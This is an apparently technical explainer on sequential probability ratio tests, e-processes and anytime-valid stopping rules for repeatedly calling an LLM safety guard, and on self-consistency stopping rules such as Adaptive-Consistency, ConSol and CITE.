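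The saving over a fixed design grows as the targets get stricter. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) calculates, using the normal distribution, that the average saving rises towards a limit of 75%. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, find the same factor for language models used as noisy classifiers. When each answer carries little information, the best fixed design needs four times as many calls as the best sequential one.

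### The optimality theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that if an SPRT has error rates α′ and β′, any other test whose two error rates are no higher needs at least as many calls on average, both when the item is benign and when it is harmful.

With the error rates held fixed, no test can use fewer calls on benign items than the sequential probability ratio test, even by using more on harmful ones. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong.

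Pabbaraju and colleagues represent a stopping rule as a grid, with each combination of "unsafe" and "safe" counts marked as block, allow or call again. They score a rule by its errors plus a penalty for each call. Starting from an arbitrary rule, they change one cell at a time, never making the score meaningfully worse, until the boundaries are two parallel lines, which means the rule stops when one verdict leads the other by a fixed number. Parallel lines are best because the prospects with a lead of two are the same after 20 calls as after two. The evidence is identical, and the penalty for earlier calls stays the same whatever the rule does next.

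The theorem has three conditions, and each can fail for a guard:

- The verdicts must be independent draws with the same probabilities, which rules out calls that reuse a random seed.
- Both hypotheses must be simple. In the example, every benign item has to have p(x) = 0.2 and every harmful one p(x) = 0.8.
- The test must be free to continue for as long as it takes. With a limit on calls, the prospects after 20 calls are no longer the same as after two, and parallel lines stop being optimal.

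The comparison is also with tests that match the error rates the SPRT achieves, which may be lower than those the operator requested. The lead-of-four rule needs the fewest calls on average to reach a 0.39% error rate, but the random mixture reaches 1% with fewer calls, averaging 5.7.

### Items between the two hypotheses

For an item with verdict probability p, whatever its value, the lead-of-four rule blocks with probability

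p⁴ / (p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴)

and the average number of calls again follows from Wald's identity.

| p(x) | Chance of a block | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008% | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.39% | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 16.5% | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16.0 |

Above 0.5 the table runs in reverse, with the chances of blocking and allowing exchanged.

At p = 0.5 the average step is zero, so the identity can't give the expected number of calls. The gambler's ruin formulas give it as the square of the lead, 4² = 16. That is more than the 13 calls the fixed design needs for 1% error, though slightly fewer than the 17 it needs to match the SPRT's actual error. These calls don't inform the decision, which is equally likely to go either way. Some items also take far longer than average, with 47% needing more than 13 calls and about 1% needing more than 60.

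Statisticians handle intermediate values of p by declaring an indifference zone, a range in which they accept either decision. The hypotheses become "p is at most 0.2" and "p is at least 0.8", with the zone between them. The error guarantee covers every item outside the zone, because the chance of a wrong decision falls as p moves further from the middle. The test still stops for items inside the zone, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

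Items in the indifference region can still take many guard calls to decide. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) gives an example in which the SPRT needs about a third of the fixed sample size when one of its hypotheses is true. The paper warns that a system built on the test can work well under regular conditions but become unresponsive under irregular ones. For a safety filter, one such condition might be a new kind of request on which the guard's verdicts are evenly split. Each of these requests would take several times the usual number of calls, and a user who learned to write them could deliberately slow the filter.

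### Capping the number of calls

The obvious protection is a cap. Suppose the program follows the lead-of-four rule but stops after a set odd number of calls and goes with the majority. Fischer and Ramdas note that for simple data and a small enough cap, one can calculate the error rates exactly. Doing so means following the probability of each possible lead from one call to the next. For the 20/80 guard the results are:

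| Cap | Error rate | Average calls, p = 0.2 or 0.8 | Average calls, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 0.87% | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| 17 | 0.53% | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| none | 0.39% | 6.6 | 16.0 |

A cap of 13 calls per message seems worthwhile. The error rate more than doubles but stays below the 1% target, and the average number of calls hardly changes for typical items. However, the original thresholds no longer guarantee the 1% target, because the program now decides some items on weak evidence. An operator who adds a cap therefore has to recompute the error rates.

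Instead of following the majority, the filter can block undecided items, allow them, or send them to a human reviewer. After 12 calls, 5.3% of typical items have not reached a lead of four. Blocking all of them would raise the rate of wrong blocks to 5.7%, and allowing all of them would raise the rate of wrong allows to 5.7%. Sending them to a human reviewer leaves both of the filter's own error rates at 0.37% but creates a lot of reviewing, particularly if many items lie near p = 0.5.

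A better design than a constant lead with a sudden cutoff would require a smaller lead as the number of calls grows, since a long undecided run suggests that p lies between the two hypothesized values and that further calls will help little. Finding the best such design is known as the Kiefer-Weiss problem. The goal is to minimize the average number of calls at the worst value of p, among all tests with given error rates at the two hypotheses.

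Novikov and colleagues computed optimal tests numerically for yes/no data. In one example, the hypotheses are that p is 40% or 50%, and a fixed design with 1% errors takes 535 observations. When p is close to the middle, the SPRT takes 519 on average, but one run in a hundred goes beyond 2,037. The optimal test averages 396, and one run in a hundred goes beyond 726. With 0.1% errors, the SPRT averages 1,173 observations, compared with 944 for the fixed design. They add that the decision at this value of p is "as useful as flipping a coin", so a test's performance at the two hypotheses matters more. The optimal tests still take roughly half as many observations there as the fixed design.

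A simpler method comes close to the optimum when the error targets are strict. The entry *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes Gary Lorden's proposal to run two one-sided tests together. For the 20/80 guard, one test compares p = 0.5 with p = 0.2 and the other compares p = 0.5 with p = 0.8. The program blocks if the evidence rules out 0.2 first and allows if it rules out 0.8 first. With both thresholds at 100, each error rate stays below 1% and the test can't run past 19 calls. The lead it requires shrinks from six at the sixth call to one at the last. However, even an item that gets the same verdict on every call takes six calls instead of four.

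### When the assumed rates are wrong

The lead of four is only right for a guard with rates of 20% and 80%. If the true rates are 10% and 90%, the rule is too cautious, with an error of 0.015% when the operator would have accepted 1%. If they are 30% and 70%, the error is 3.3% and the average number of calls rises to 9.3. Overestimating a guard is the worst mistake because the error is then higher than the operator expects. An operator who believes the rates are 10% and 90% will stop at a lead of three and expect an error of 0.14%, but if the rates are really 20% and 80%, the error is 1.5%, eleven times as high.

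This suggests basing the two rates on the harder items in each group. If most benign items have a p(x) below 0.1 but a fair number reach 0.25, the null hypothesis should be 0.25. The clear items will then need a few more calls, but the error guarantee will also cover the harder ones.

An average rate is a particularly bad choice. Suppose the guard returns "unsafe" on 20% of calls for benign items, as the operator assumed, but p(x) is 0.05 for three quarters of those items and 0.65 for the rest. The lead-of-four rule then blocks almost none of the first group and 92% of the second. It wrongly blocks 23% of benign items overall, compared with 0.39% if every item had a rate of 20%, and 20% if the guard were called only once. Guards and judges are inconsistent mainly on a minority of items, so this kind of mixture is more realistic than a single shared rate.

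Some sequential tests keep their error guarantee even when the exact rate of "unsafe" verdicts on harmful items is unknown. They still require an upper limit on that rate for benign items.

### Guards with unequal error rates

Few guards are as symmetric as the 20/80 one. Take a guard that returns "unsafe" on 5% of calls for benign items and on 60% for harmful ones. It seldom raises a false alarm, but it misses a lot. The steps of the likelihood ratio are now very different:

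- "unsafe" multiplies it by 0.60/0.05 = 12
- "safe" multiplies it by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42

With the same thresholds of 99 and 1/99, two "unsafe" verdicts in a row are enough to block, since 12 × 12 = 144, while allowing takes six "safe" verdicts in a row. It takes about three "safe" verdicts to cancel one "unsafe". Neither a simple lead nor a majority vote works any longer, because one "unsafe" and two "safe" verdicts give a ratio of 2.1, which slightly favors harmful.

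Computing the probabilities call by call gives error rates of about 0.5% in both directions. Harmful items need 4.7 calls on average and benign items 7.4. Benign items need more because D(benign‖harmful) is only 0.70, while D(harmful‖benign) is 1.14. Most of the evidence on a benign item comes from "safe" verdicts, which are weak evidence because the guard also returns them for 40% of calls on harmful items. Most traffic is benign, so the smaller divergence largely determines the operator's bill.

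A second guard with the opposite weakness would help, such as one that returns "unsafe" on 95% of calls for harmful items but also on 40% of calls for benign ones. Used alone, it would wrongly block many messages. But its "safe" verdicts are strong evidence, each dividing the ratio by 12, and on benign items it provides 1.14 units of evidence per call, compared with the first guard's 0.70.

Li, Liang and colleagues analyze the general case of this situation, where models differ in price, speed and accuracy on each class. Their policy keeps one running likelihood ratio. It calls the model that most efficiently confirms the answer the ratio currently favors, and switches to the other model when the ratio favors the other answer. As the error target approaches zero, two well-chosen models come close to the lowest possible cost, however many others are available, whereas using only the best single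 model can cost arbitrarily more. Like Wald's original test, the policy assumes each model's accuracy on each class is known.

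## Keeping the error rate when the stopping time depends on the data

Wald's error rates hold for an operator who sets two thresholds in advance and follows them. Operators often improvise instead. For example, an engineer might make eight calls, find them inconclusive and make five more, or stop early because the queue is long. Statisticians call it optional stopping when the results so far influence when data collection ends, and it can raise the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test far above its nominal level.

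### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

A 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty, provided the analyst runs it once on a sample of fixed size. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the error rate for an analyst who repeats the test at equal intervals as data come in and stops at the first significant result:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false rejection |
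|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The figures are for a two-sided test on normally distributed data, and other kinds of data give broadly similar results. Simulations cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* found an error rate of up to 14.3% when the data are tested at ten observations and then four more times. The last row is 100% because the test statistic keeps fluctuating even when the null hypothesis is true, and with enough observations it will cross any fixed cutoff.

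The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Guard verdicts behave the same way. Suppose an operator tests an item with p(x) = 0.5 after every call, and blocks it as soon as "unsafe" verdicts significantly outnumber "safe" ones at the 5% level. This happens after five "unsafe" verdicts in a row, seven out of eight, nine out of eleven and so on. The operator would wrongly block less than 5% of such items by testing only once, at any fixed call among the first 20, but blocks 9.9% of them within 20 calls by testing after every call.

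One remedy is to use a stricter cutoff for each test. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten tests at a level of 1.07% have an overall error rate of 5%. This works when the number of tests is planned in advance, but an operator who doesn't know how many tests there will be needs a different measure of evidence.

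### Evidence as winnings in a fair game

A gambler starts with one coin and bets on each verdict before it arrives, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. If the null is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. So if the gambler turns one coin into 100, either the gambler was very lucky or the null is false.

A martingale is the gambler's wealth in a fair game. Whatever has happened so far, the average wealth after the next bet equals the wealth now. If M_t is the wealth after verdicts v₁ to v_t, then

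E[ M_t | v₁, …, v_(t−1) ] = M_(t−1)

where E[ · | · ] is the average given the verdicts already seen. In a supermartingale the game is fair or worse, so "=" becomes "≤". A test supermartingale also starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the null allows many values of p(x), the inequality has to hold for every one of them.

The most general version is the e-process. It needs the idea of a stopping time, a rule τ that decides whether to stop after t verdicts using only what the operator has seen by then. An e-process is a non-negative running quantity E_t such that

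E_P[ E_τ ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ and every distribution P in the null

The average value of an e-process at the moment of stopping is at most 1 under the null, whatever the stopping rule. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales. Ramdas and colleagues describe these as the smallest wealth across several games played at once, each against a different part of the null.

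### Ville's inequality and the likelihood ratio

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939, several years before Wald's test, that a gambler in such a game is unlikely ever to become rich:

P( E_t ≥ 1/α at some time t ) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/α and otherwise plays forever. The average wealth is still at most 1, because a gambler who can't see the future gains nothing by choosing when to leave a fair game. Wealth is at least 1/α in runs that reach the target and at least zero in the others, so the average is at least 1/α times the chance of reaching the target. That chance is therefore at most α.

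A test that rejects the null when E_t reaches 1/α is called anytime-valid. Its error bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check E_t as often as they like and stop the calls for any reason.

The likelihood ratio Λ from the SPRT is the simplest example. For a benign item, the next call of the 20/80 guard multiplies Λ by 4 with probability 0.2 and by 1/4 with probability 0.8, and

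0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1

The average multiplier under the null is always 1. If P₀ and P₁ are the verdict probabilities under the null and the alternative, the average is Σ P₀(v) · P₁(v)/P₀(v) = Σ P₁(v) = 1.

The SPRT's limit on wrong blocks therefore still holds under optional stopping. Suppose the operator drops the lower threshold, so that no item is ever allowed, and keeps calling the guard until it reaches a lead of four. The chance of ever blocking a benign item is then (0.2/0.8)⁴ = 1/256, barely more than the 1/257 under the ordinary rule. Ville's inequality gives a bound of exactly 1/256 for this lead. The gap between 1/256 and the operator's 1% target is due to overshoot, which Ramdas and colleagues name as the main source of slack in the inequality when data arrive one at a time.

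The bound also covers the highest value the evidence ever reaches. If an operator sends calls in parallel and Λ crosses 100, the rejection stands even if two late "safe" verdicts then bring Λ back down. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) discusses the matching rule for reporting results, in which one divided by the highest evidence so far is an upper bound on a p-value (the probability under the null of a result at least this extreme).

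Benign items need not share one value of p(x) either. For an item with verdict probability p, the average multiplier is 4p + (1 − p)/4, which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 0.2, so the same bound on wrong blocks covers every benign item up to that limit. An operator has to learn the limit from labeled traffic, but the bound doesn't require harmful items to have a rate of 0.8, because that figure only determines how the gambler bets.

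### When the operator does not know the guard's rates

An operator without labels can ask the easier question of whether p(x) is above one half. The null hypothesis is then that the guard returns "unsafe" on at most half of its calls for this item. Rejecting it shows that the guard returns "unsafe" more often than not, but not that this verdict is correct.

Under this null, an even-money bet on "unsafe" is fair or worse. A gambler who stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on every call multiplies it by 1 + λ when the guard returns "unsafe" and by 1 − λ when it returns "safe". After u "unsafe" and s "safe" verdicts the wealth is

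(1 + λ)^u · (1 − λ)^s

The average multiplier is 1 + λ(2p − 1), which is at most 1 when p ≤ 0.5, so the wealth is a test supermartingale for any λ between 0 and 1. It is also the likelihood ratio of a verdict probability of (1 + λ)/2 against one of 0.5. Wealth grows fastest when λ = 2p − 1, but the operator doesn't know p.

The mixture method gets around this by dividing the initial coin evenly among gamblers with every possible λ and adding up their wealth. In terms of verdict probabilities, that is a uniform prior on the interval from 0.5 to 1. The evidence becomes

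E = ∫₀¹ (1 + λ)^u · (1 − λ)^s dλ

An average of fair games is still a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies. When all n verdicts are "unsafe", the integral is

E = (2^(n+1) − 1) / (n + 1)

This gives evidence of 1.5 after one call, 6.2 after four, 56.8 after eight and 102.3 after nine. A 1% bound requires evidence of 100, which takes nine unanimous verdicts.

The SPRT for the 20/80 guard needs only four calls. Three of the five extra calls come from the harder null. At even money, even a gambler who stakes everything can only double their wealth on each "unsafe" verdict, and it takes seven doublings to pass 100. The other two calls come from hedging, which is needed because a gambler who stakes everything goes bankrupt after a single "safe" verdict and can never recover.

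In return, the operator doesn't need to know the guard's rates, and the bound holds for every item with p(x) up to 0.5. The lead-of-four rule blocks 16.5% of items with p(x) = 0.4 and half of those with p(x) = 0.5, whereas the mixture test blocks at most 1% of either group, however long it runs.

Unanimous runs make the mixture test look cheaper than it is, because each dissenting verdict sets it back a long way:

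| "Safe" verdicts so far | "Unsafe" verdicts needed for evidence of 100 | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 |

Under the lead-of-four rule, one "safe" verdict costs one more "unsafe" to cancel it. Here it costs four.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, estimate the number of calls needed as roughly ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true verdict probability and one half. This rule of thumb assumes the bets track the true probability well, so a mixture needs somewhat more calls.

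| p(x) | Approximate calls for a 1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 229 |
| 0.55 | 920 |

The 20/80 guard's SPRT averages 6.6 calls for a typical harmful item. Knowing the guard's rates therefore saves well over half the calls at p(x) = 0.8, which is a strong reason to label some traffic.

Instead of using a mixture, the operator can estimate p(x) from the verdicts so far and use that estimate to set the next bet. Ramdas and colleagues call this the plug-in method. The estimate needs smoothing, because if the first three verdicts are all "unsafe", the raw estimate is p(x) = 1, and the gambler would stake everything on the fourth being "unsafe" too.

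### What the bound does not promise

Ville's inequality limits only false rejections of one null hypothesis, so a test that never rejects anything satisfies it, as does a test with badly chosen bets. Suppose the 20/80 operator meets a new kind of harmful request for which the guard returns "unsafe" on 40% of calls, twice the benign limit. The bets assume 80%, so each call reduces the evidence on average, and the chance of ever reaching a lead of four is (0.4/0.6)⁴, about 20%. Bets tuned to a rate of 40% would have the same wrong-block bound but would eventually reach 100, after roughly 44 calls.

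A limit on the number of calls has a similar effect. Suppose the operator uses the mixture test, stops after 20 calls and allows whatever is undecided. For a harmful item with p(x) = 0.8, the test statistic reaches 100 within 20 calls only 35% of the time, so the filter lets 65% of such items through. A simple majority of 13 calls would let through fewer than 1%. The majority vote does better here because it does not have to limit its error rate on items near p(x) = 0.5, and it blocks half of those.

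Some of that lost power can be recovered. With p(x) = 0.5, the capped test wrongly rejects only 0.31% of the time, well below the permitted 1%, because the bound allows for an unlimited number of calls. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an analyst who sets a maximum number of calls in advance can use a lower threshold. For the mixture test with at most 20 calls, a threshold of 50 keeps the error at 0.76% and raises the share of harmful items blocked from 35% to 51%. The operator can still stop early, but continuing past call 20 may break the guarantee.

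*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) offers another way to use evidence that falls short of the threshold. When the calls end, the analyst draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if the evidence is at least U/α. With evidence of 40 and a 1% bound, the filter blocks with probability 40%. The error bound still holds, but blocking at random would be hard to defend to users.

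Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated drug trials with 20 equally spaced looks. An anytime-valid e-process detected a real effect 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a conventional design calibrated to those looks. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process detected the effect more often than the conventional design. An operator with a fixed schedule therefore gives up detection power for flexibility that may never be needed.

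The bound also gives no protection against wrong allows. Failing to reject "the guard does not favor 'unsafe'" is not evidence that it favors "safe". For that, the operator has to run a second test in the opposite direction, which Sokolova and Sokolov call a reciprocal e-process. Its null is that p(x) is at least 0.5, and it bets on "safe":

E′ = ∫₀¹ (1 + λ)^s · (1 − λ)^u dλ

The filter blocks when E reaches 1/α and allows when E′ reaches 1/β.

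The SPRT allowed the question about household cleaners after two "unsafe" and six "safe" verdicts. For the same eight verdicts, E is 0.18 and E′ is 1.85. The value of E′ slightly favours allowing the question, but it is far below the required 100. The SPRT could decide this early because it treated the guard's rates as known.

If p(x) is exactly 0.5, both null hypotheses are true, so with α and β at 1% the pair of tests has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching a decision. The SPRT always reaches a decision on such an item. An operator who uses the pair of tests therefore needs a cap on calls and somewhere to send undecided items.

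### Certifying one answer among several

When a guard has only two labels, the more frequent one always makes up more than half of the answers. Many guards also name a hazard category, so their most frequent answer may fall short of half. Most work on the second case concerns self-consistency, a technique that asks a language model the same question many times and returns the most common answer.

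Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate runs two betting games at once. Before each new answer arrives, the program records the current leader and runner-up. In one game, it bets on the leader against the runner-up and ignores all other answers. In the other, it bets on the leader against all the remaining answers combined. The program stops when its wealth in each game has reached 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Because both games must reach 1/ε, the program doesn't need to split ε between them. If either null hypothesis is true, the wealth in that game will stay below 1/ε and prevent the program from stopping with probability at least 1 − ε.

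The leader can pass both tests without an absolute majority when the shares are 45%, 40% and 15%. A leader with a 25% share will almost never pass when the rest is split among many rare answers, even if no rival has more than 5%.

The program has to name the leader before the answer arrives, because otherwise the evidence can average more than 1 even when the labels are equally likely. With two such labels, a program that waits for the first verdict and then credits whichever label came up gets mixture evidence of 1.5 every time. Under the certificate's rule, the first verdict can count against the eventual winner. If the program breaks the initial tie in favor of "safe" and the guard returns only "unsafe", the first bet loses and the evidence takes 14 calls to reach 100 instead of nine.

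Choosing the candidate from the votes causes a further problem when there are many labels. Suppose an operator runs a separate test for each of twelve hazard categories, each at a 1% error rate, and accepts the first category to pass. Eleven of the categories are wrong, so the chance of accepting a wrong one could be as high as 11%. The usual correction divides the permitted error among the candidates. If there are only two labels and p(x) is not 0.5, only one label can be wrong, so an operator who runs both tests from the first call needs no correction.

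Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, found a gap in the certificate's guarantee. Its theorem covers cases where the same null is true at every step, but the leading answer can change. A wrong answer may take the lead after the right answer has built up evidence, and that evidence then counts toward the wrong answer. They describe a repair that tracks evidence separately for each combination of leader and rivals, and divides ε among the combinations. If K combinations share ε equally, the logarithm of the threshold rises by ln K. The gap may matter little in practice, since in their simulations the original certificate's false-certification rate never exceeded 1.4%, against a limit of 5%.

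Their own method, CITE, avoids the problem by fixing the candidate before the first call. It certifies that this label is the single most frequent answer, whatever its share. The program must meet two conditions:

- The evidence for the candidate against its closest observed rival, built from the same (1 + λ) and (1 − λ) bets, reaches 3/ε.
- A lower limit on the candidate's probability exceeds an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not appeared yet.

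The second condition guards against the chance that a common answer has not yet appeared. An answer with probability u stays unseen through t calls with probability (1 − u)^t, which soon becomes negligible unless u is small. The threshold is 3/ε because the permitted error is split equally among the evidence and the two limits.

CITE handles long tails much better than the Martingale Majority Certificate. In a simulated distribution meant to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified the right label in 93% of runs within 512 samples, while the Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% within 2,048. The number of samples CITE needs depends on the candidate's share and its lead over the closest rival, and doesn't grow with the number of possible answers. When the lead is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

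For a guard with two labels, the majority label is also the most frequent one, and the null already specifies "unsafe" as the candidate, so the plain mixture test is enough. An operator who wants to certify a hazard category could use a few pilot calls to choose the candidate, then count only later calls as evidence. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) select the candidate this way in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, and they also show that correlated draws change the null under which the test controls the error rate.

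None of these certificates covers whether the answer is correct. Ota and colleagues describe theirs as "distinct from answer correctness". *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the error of a vote falls exponentially with the number of samples when the correct answer is the most frequent one, but an operator can't check that condition by sampling.

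### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians think the stopping rule should not matter. Suppose a guard returns seven "unsafe" verdicts and then one "safe". The p-value against p(x) = 0.5 depends on when the operator planned to stop, even though the verdicts are the same. If the plan was to make eight calls, the p-value is the chance of at least seven "unsafe" verdicts in eight, or 3.5%. If the plan was to call until the first "safe", it is the chance that the first seven verdicts are all "unsafe", or 0.8%.

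The likelihood principle holds that the evidence in a set of data lies entirely in how probable each hypothesis makes those data. On this view the operator's intentions are irrelevant. Bayes' rule follows the principle:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The decision to make another call depends only on the verdicts so far, so it is equally probable under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio. E-processes share part of this advantage, since the mixture evidence for the eight verdicts above is 7.0 under either plan.

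The posterior gives the probability that a blocked message is harmful, which the error rates alone do not. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the 20/80 guard with the lead-of-four rule blocks nearly all the harmful messages and about 39 of the 9,900 benign ones. Those 39 are only 0.39% of the benign messages but 28% of the blocked ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by a likelihood ratio of 256 yields a 72% chance that a blocked message is harmful. The posterior is correct whatever the stopping rule, provided the base rate and the guard's rates are correct.

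Stopping at a posterior threshold can raise the error rate when the prior is a convenient default. Suppose an operator assumes that every value of p(x) from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and blocks once the posterior probability that p(x) exceeds 0.5 reaches 99%. Six unanimous verdicts are enough to trigger a block. For an item with p(x) = 0.5, this rule blocks 3.5% of the time within 20 calls, and almost surely if there is no limit on calls. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial simulations, stopping at a posterior probability of 97.5% gave an error rate of about 13.5% with 20 looks. They had to raise the threshold to about 99.8% to get the intended 2.5% error rate.

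The Bayesian calculation is correct. If p(x) really were spread evenly between 0 and 1, at least 99% of the items that the rule blocks would have p(x) above 0.5. The posterior is correct on average over the items the prior describes, whereas an e-process limits the error for each value of p(x) in the null separately. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) make this point mathematically in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*: a Bayes factor, which compares two hypotheses after averaging each over a prior, has an average of 1 under the averaged null but not necessarily under every member of it. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does not harm inference when the prior states the analyst's actual beliefs, and direct their criticism at default priors.

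For a safety filter, the two approaches can recommend different actions on the same verdicts. Polson and colleagues give the Bayesian cutoff for choosing between two actions, which for a filter means blocking when the likelihood ratio is at least

(prior chance of benign × cost of a wrong block) / (prior chance of harmful × cost of a wrong allow)

If 1% of messages are harmful and a wrong allow is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the likelihood ratio cutoff for blocking is 9.9. The 20/80 guard exceeds it at a lead of two, where the ratio is 16. Ville's inequality then guarantees only that at most one in sixteen benign messages is wrongly blocked, so an operator who has promised users a rate of 1% can't use this cutoff, even if the ten-to-one weighting is right.

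## Stopping rules tested on repeated language-model answers

Most experiments with stopping rules use question answering. A language model answers the same mathematics or science question repeatedly, and the rule ends the sampling once one answer is far enough ahead. The usual baseline is a self-consistency vote over 40 samples, and a good rule matches its accuracy with far fewer.

These results transfer only partly to a guard, because a guard has two possible answers. Two wrong solutions to a mathematics problem rarely give the same number, so a match is strong evidence that both are right. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, had models solve each problem both in words and by writing a program, and stopped when the two methods agreed, which took only two samples on 78.6% of problems. But two wrong verdicts from a guard on the same item always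 match. Two calls of the 20/80 guard match on 68% of items, and 5.9% of those matching pairs are wrong.

Question-answering studies also report a single accuracy figure, whereas an operator needs separate rates for wrong blocks and wrong allows.

### Adaptive-Consistency

The best-known rule is Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Saparkhan and colleagues describe it, the program counts the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂. It starts from the assumption that the leader's true share θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The votes turn this into a Beta distribution, and the program stops when most of that distribution lies above one half:

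P(θ > 0.5) ≥ 0.95, where θ follows Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

After n unanimous votes the probability is 1 − 0.5^(n+1), which is 93.8% for three votes and 96.9% for four. The program therefore stops after four calls if the guard always returns the same verdict. But a guard with p(x) = 0.5 also produces four matching verdicts one time in eight.

More false alarms follow because the program checks again after every call. Over 40 calls, it declares a majority on 42% of items with p(x) = 0.5, and half of those declarations are "unsafe". As with other default priors, a 95% posterior probability does not mean a 5% error rate.

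The rule also spends its calls less efficiently than the SPRT when the operator knows the guard's rates. Each dissenting vote raises the lead it requires, whereas the SPRT's required lead for the 20/80 guard stays the same:

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 8 | 17 | 9 |

With a limit of 40 calls, Adaptive-Consistency has an error rate of 0.19% on the 20/80 guard and takes 8.7 calls on average. A fixed lead of five has a lower error rate, 0.10%, and takes fewer calls, 8.3 on average. Adaptive-Consistency has the advantage of requiring no labeled data.

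### ConSol and its settings

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Beta rule with Wald's test to address the problem of repeated checking. Its program, ConSol, uses only the counts of the two most common answers. The null hypothesis is that both are equally likely, and the alternative is that the leader gets slightly more than half of their combined votes. One version fixes that share at 0.5001, and the other averages over a narrow range of shares just above one half.

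The tests used small OpenAI models on three benchmarks: AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, ConSol SPRT | Accuracy, ConSol mixture | Tokens saved, SPRT | Tokens saved, Adaptive-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini low, AIME24 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 63.9% | 47.9% |
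| o3-mini medium, AIME24 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% | 62.8% |
| o3-mini high, AIME24 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% | 64.6% |
| o3-mini low, GPQA Diamond | 68.2% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 86.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 94.2% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 82.8% |

These are large savings at similar accuracy. The increase from 70% to 80% is a difference of three problems. Lee and colleagues attribute it to ConSol's higher limit of 256 samples, which lets it keep sampling on uncertain questions after the other methods have stopped.

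The settings are unusual, however. With hypotheses as close as 0.5 and 0.5001, one vote changes the log-likelihood ratio by only 0.0002. At conventional error rates of 5% and 10%, the leader would need to be more than 14,000 votes ahead. ConSol avoids this by keeping alpha at 0.05 and raising beta to 0.949976. Wald's upper threshold then becomes

A = (1 − 0.949976) / 0.05 = 1.00048

The logarithm of the upper threshold is 0.00048. A two-vote lead contributes 0.00040 and a three-vote lead contributes 0.00060, so the program stops when the leader is three votes ahead. The lower threshold has no effect, because the program always counts the more common answer as the leader, and even an unbroken tie would not reach that threshold within 256 samples.

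The mixture version has a beta of 0.94994 and also stops once the leading answer is three votes ahead. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it stopped after 63 samples, with nine votes for one answer and six for each of the next three. Both versions apply the same rule, so differences in their accuracy, such as 66.7% against 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, are probably sampling noise.

Wald's guarantee is very weak at these settings. His bound on the false rejection rate, α / (1 − β), is 0.05 / 0.050024, or 99.95%. With two labels and p(x) = 0.5, one label almost always gets three votes ahead eventually, after nine calls on average. ConSol would therefore declare a dominant verdict on practically every such item, even though its nominal alpha is 5%.

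The rule can still be useful for a guard because it is the lead-of-three rule, which gives the 20/80 guard a 1.5% error rate with 4.8 calls on average. That error rate comes from the guard's measured rates, not from ConSol's alpha. An operator who wants this rule should set the lead directly, because beta is an awkward way to control it. In the first version, lowering beta from 0.949976 to 0.9499 raises the required lead from three to ten.

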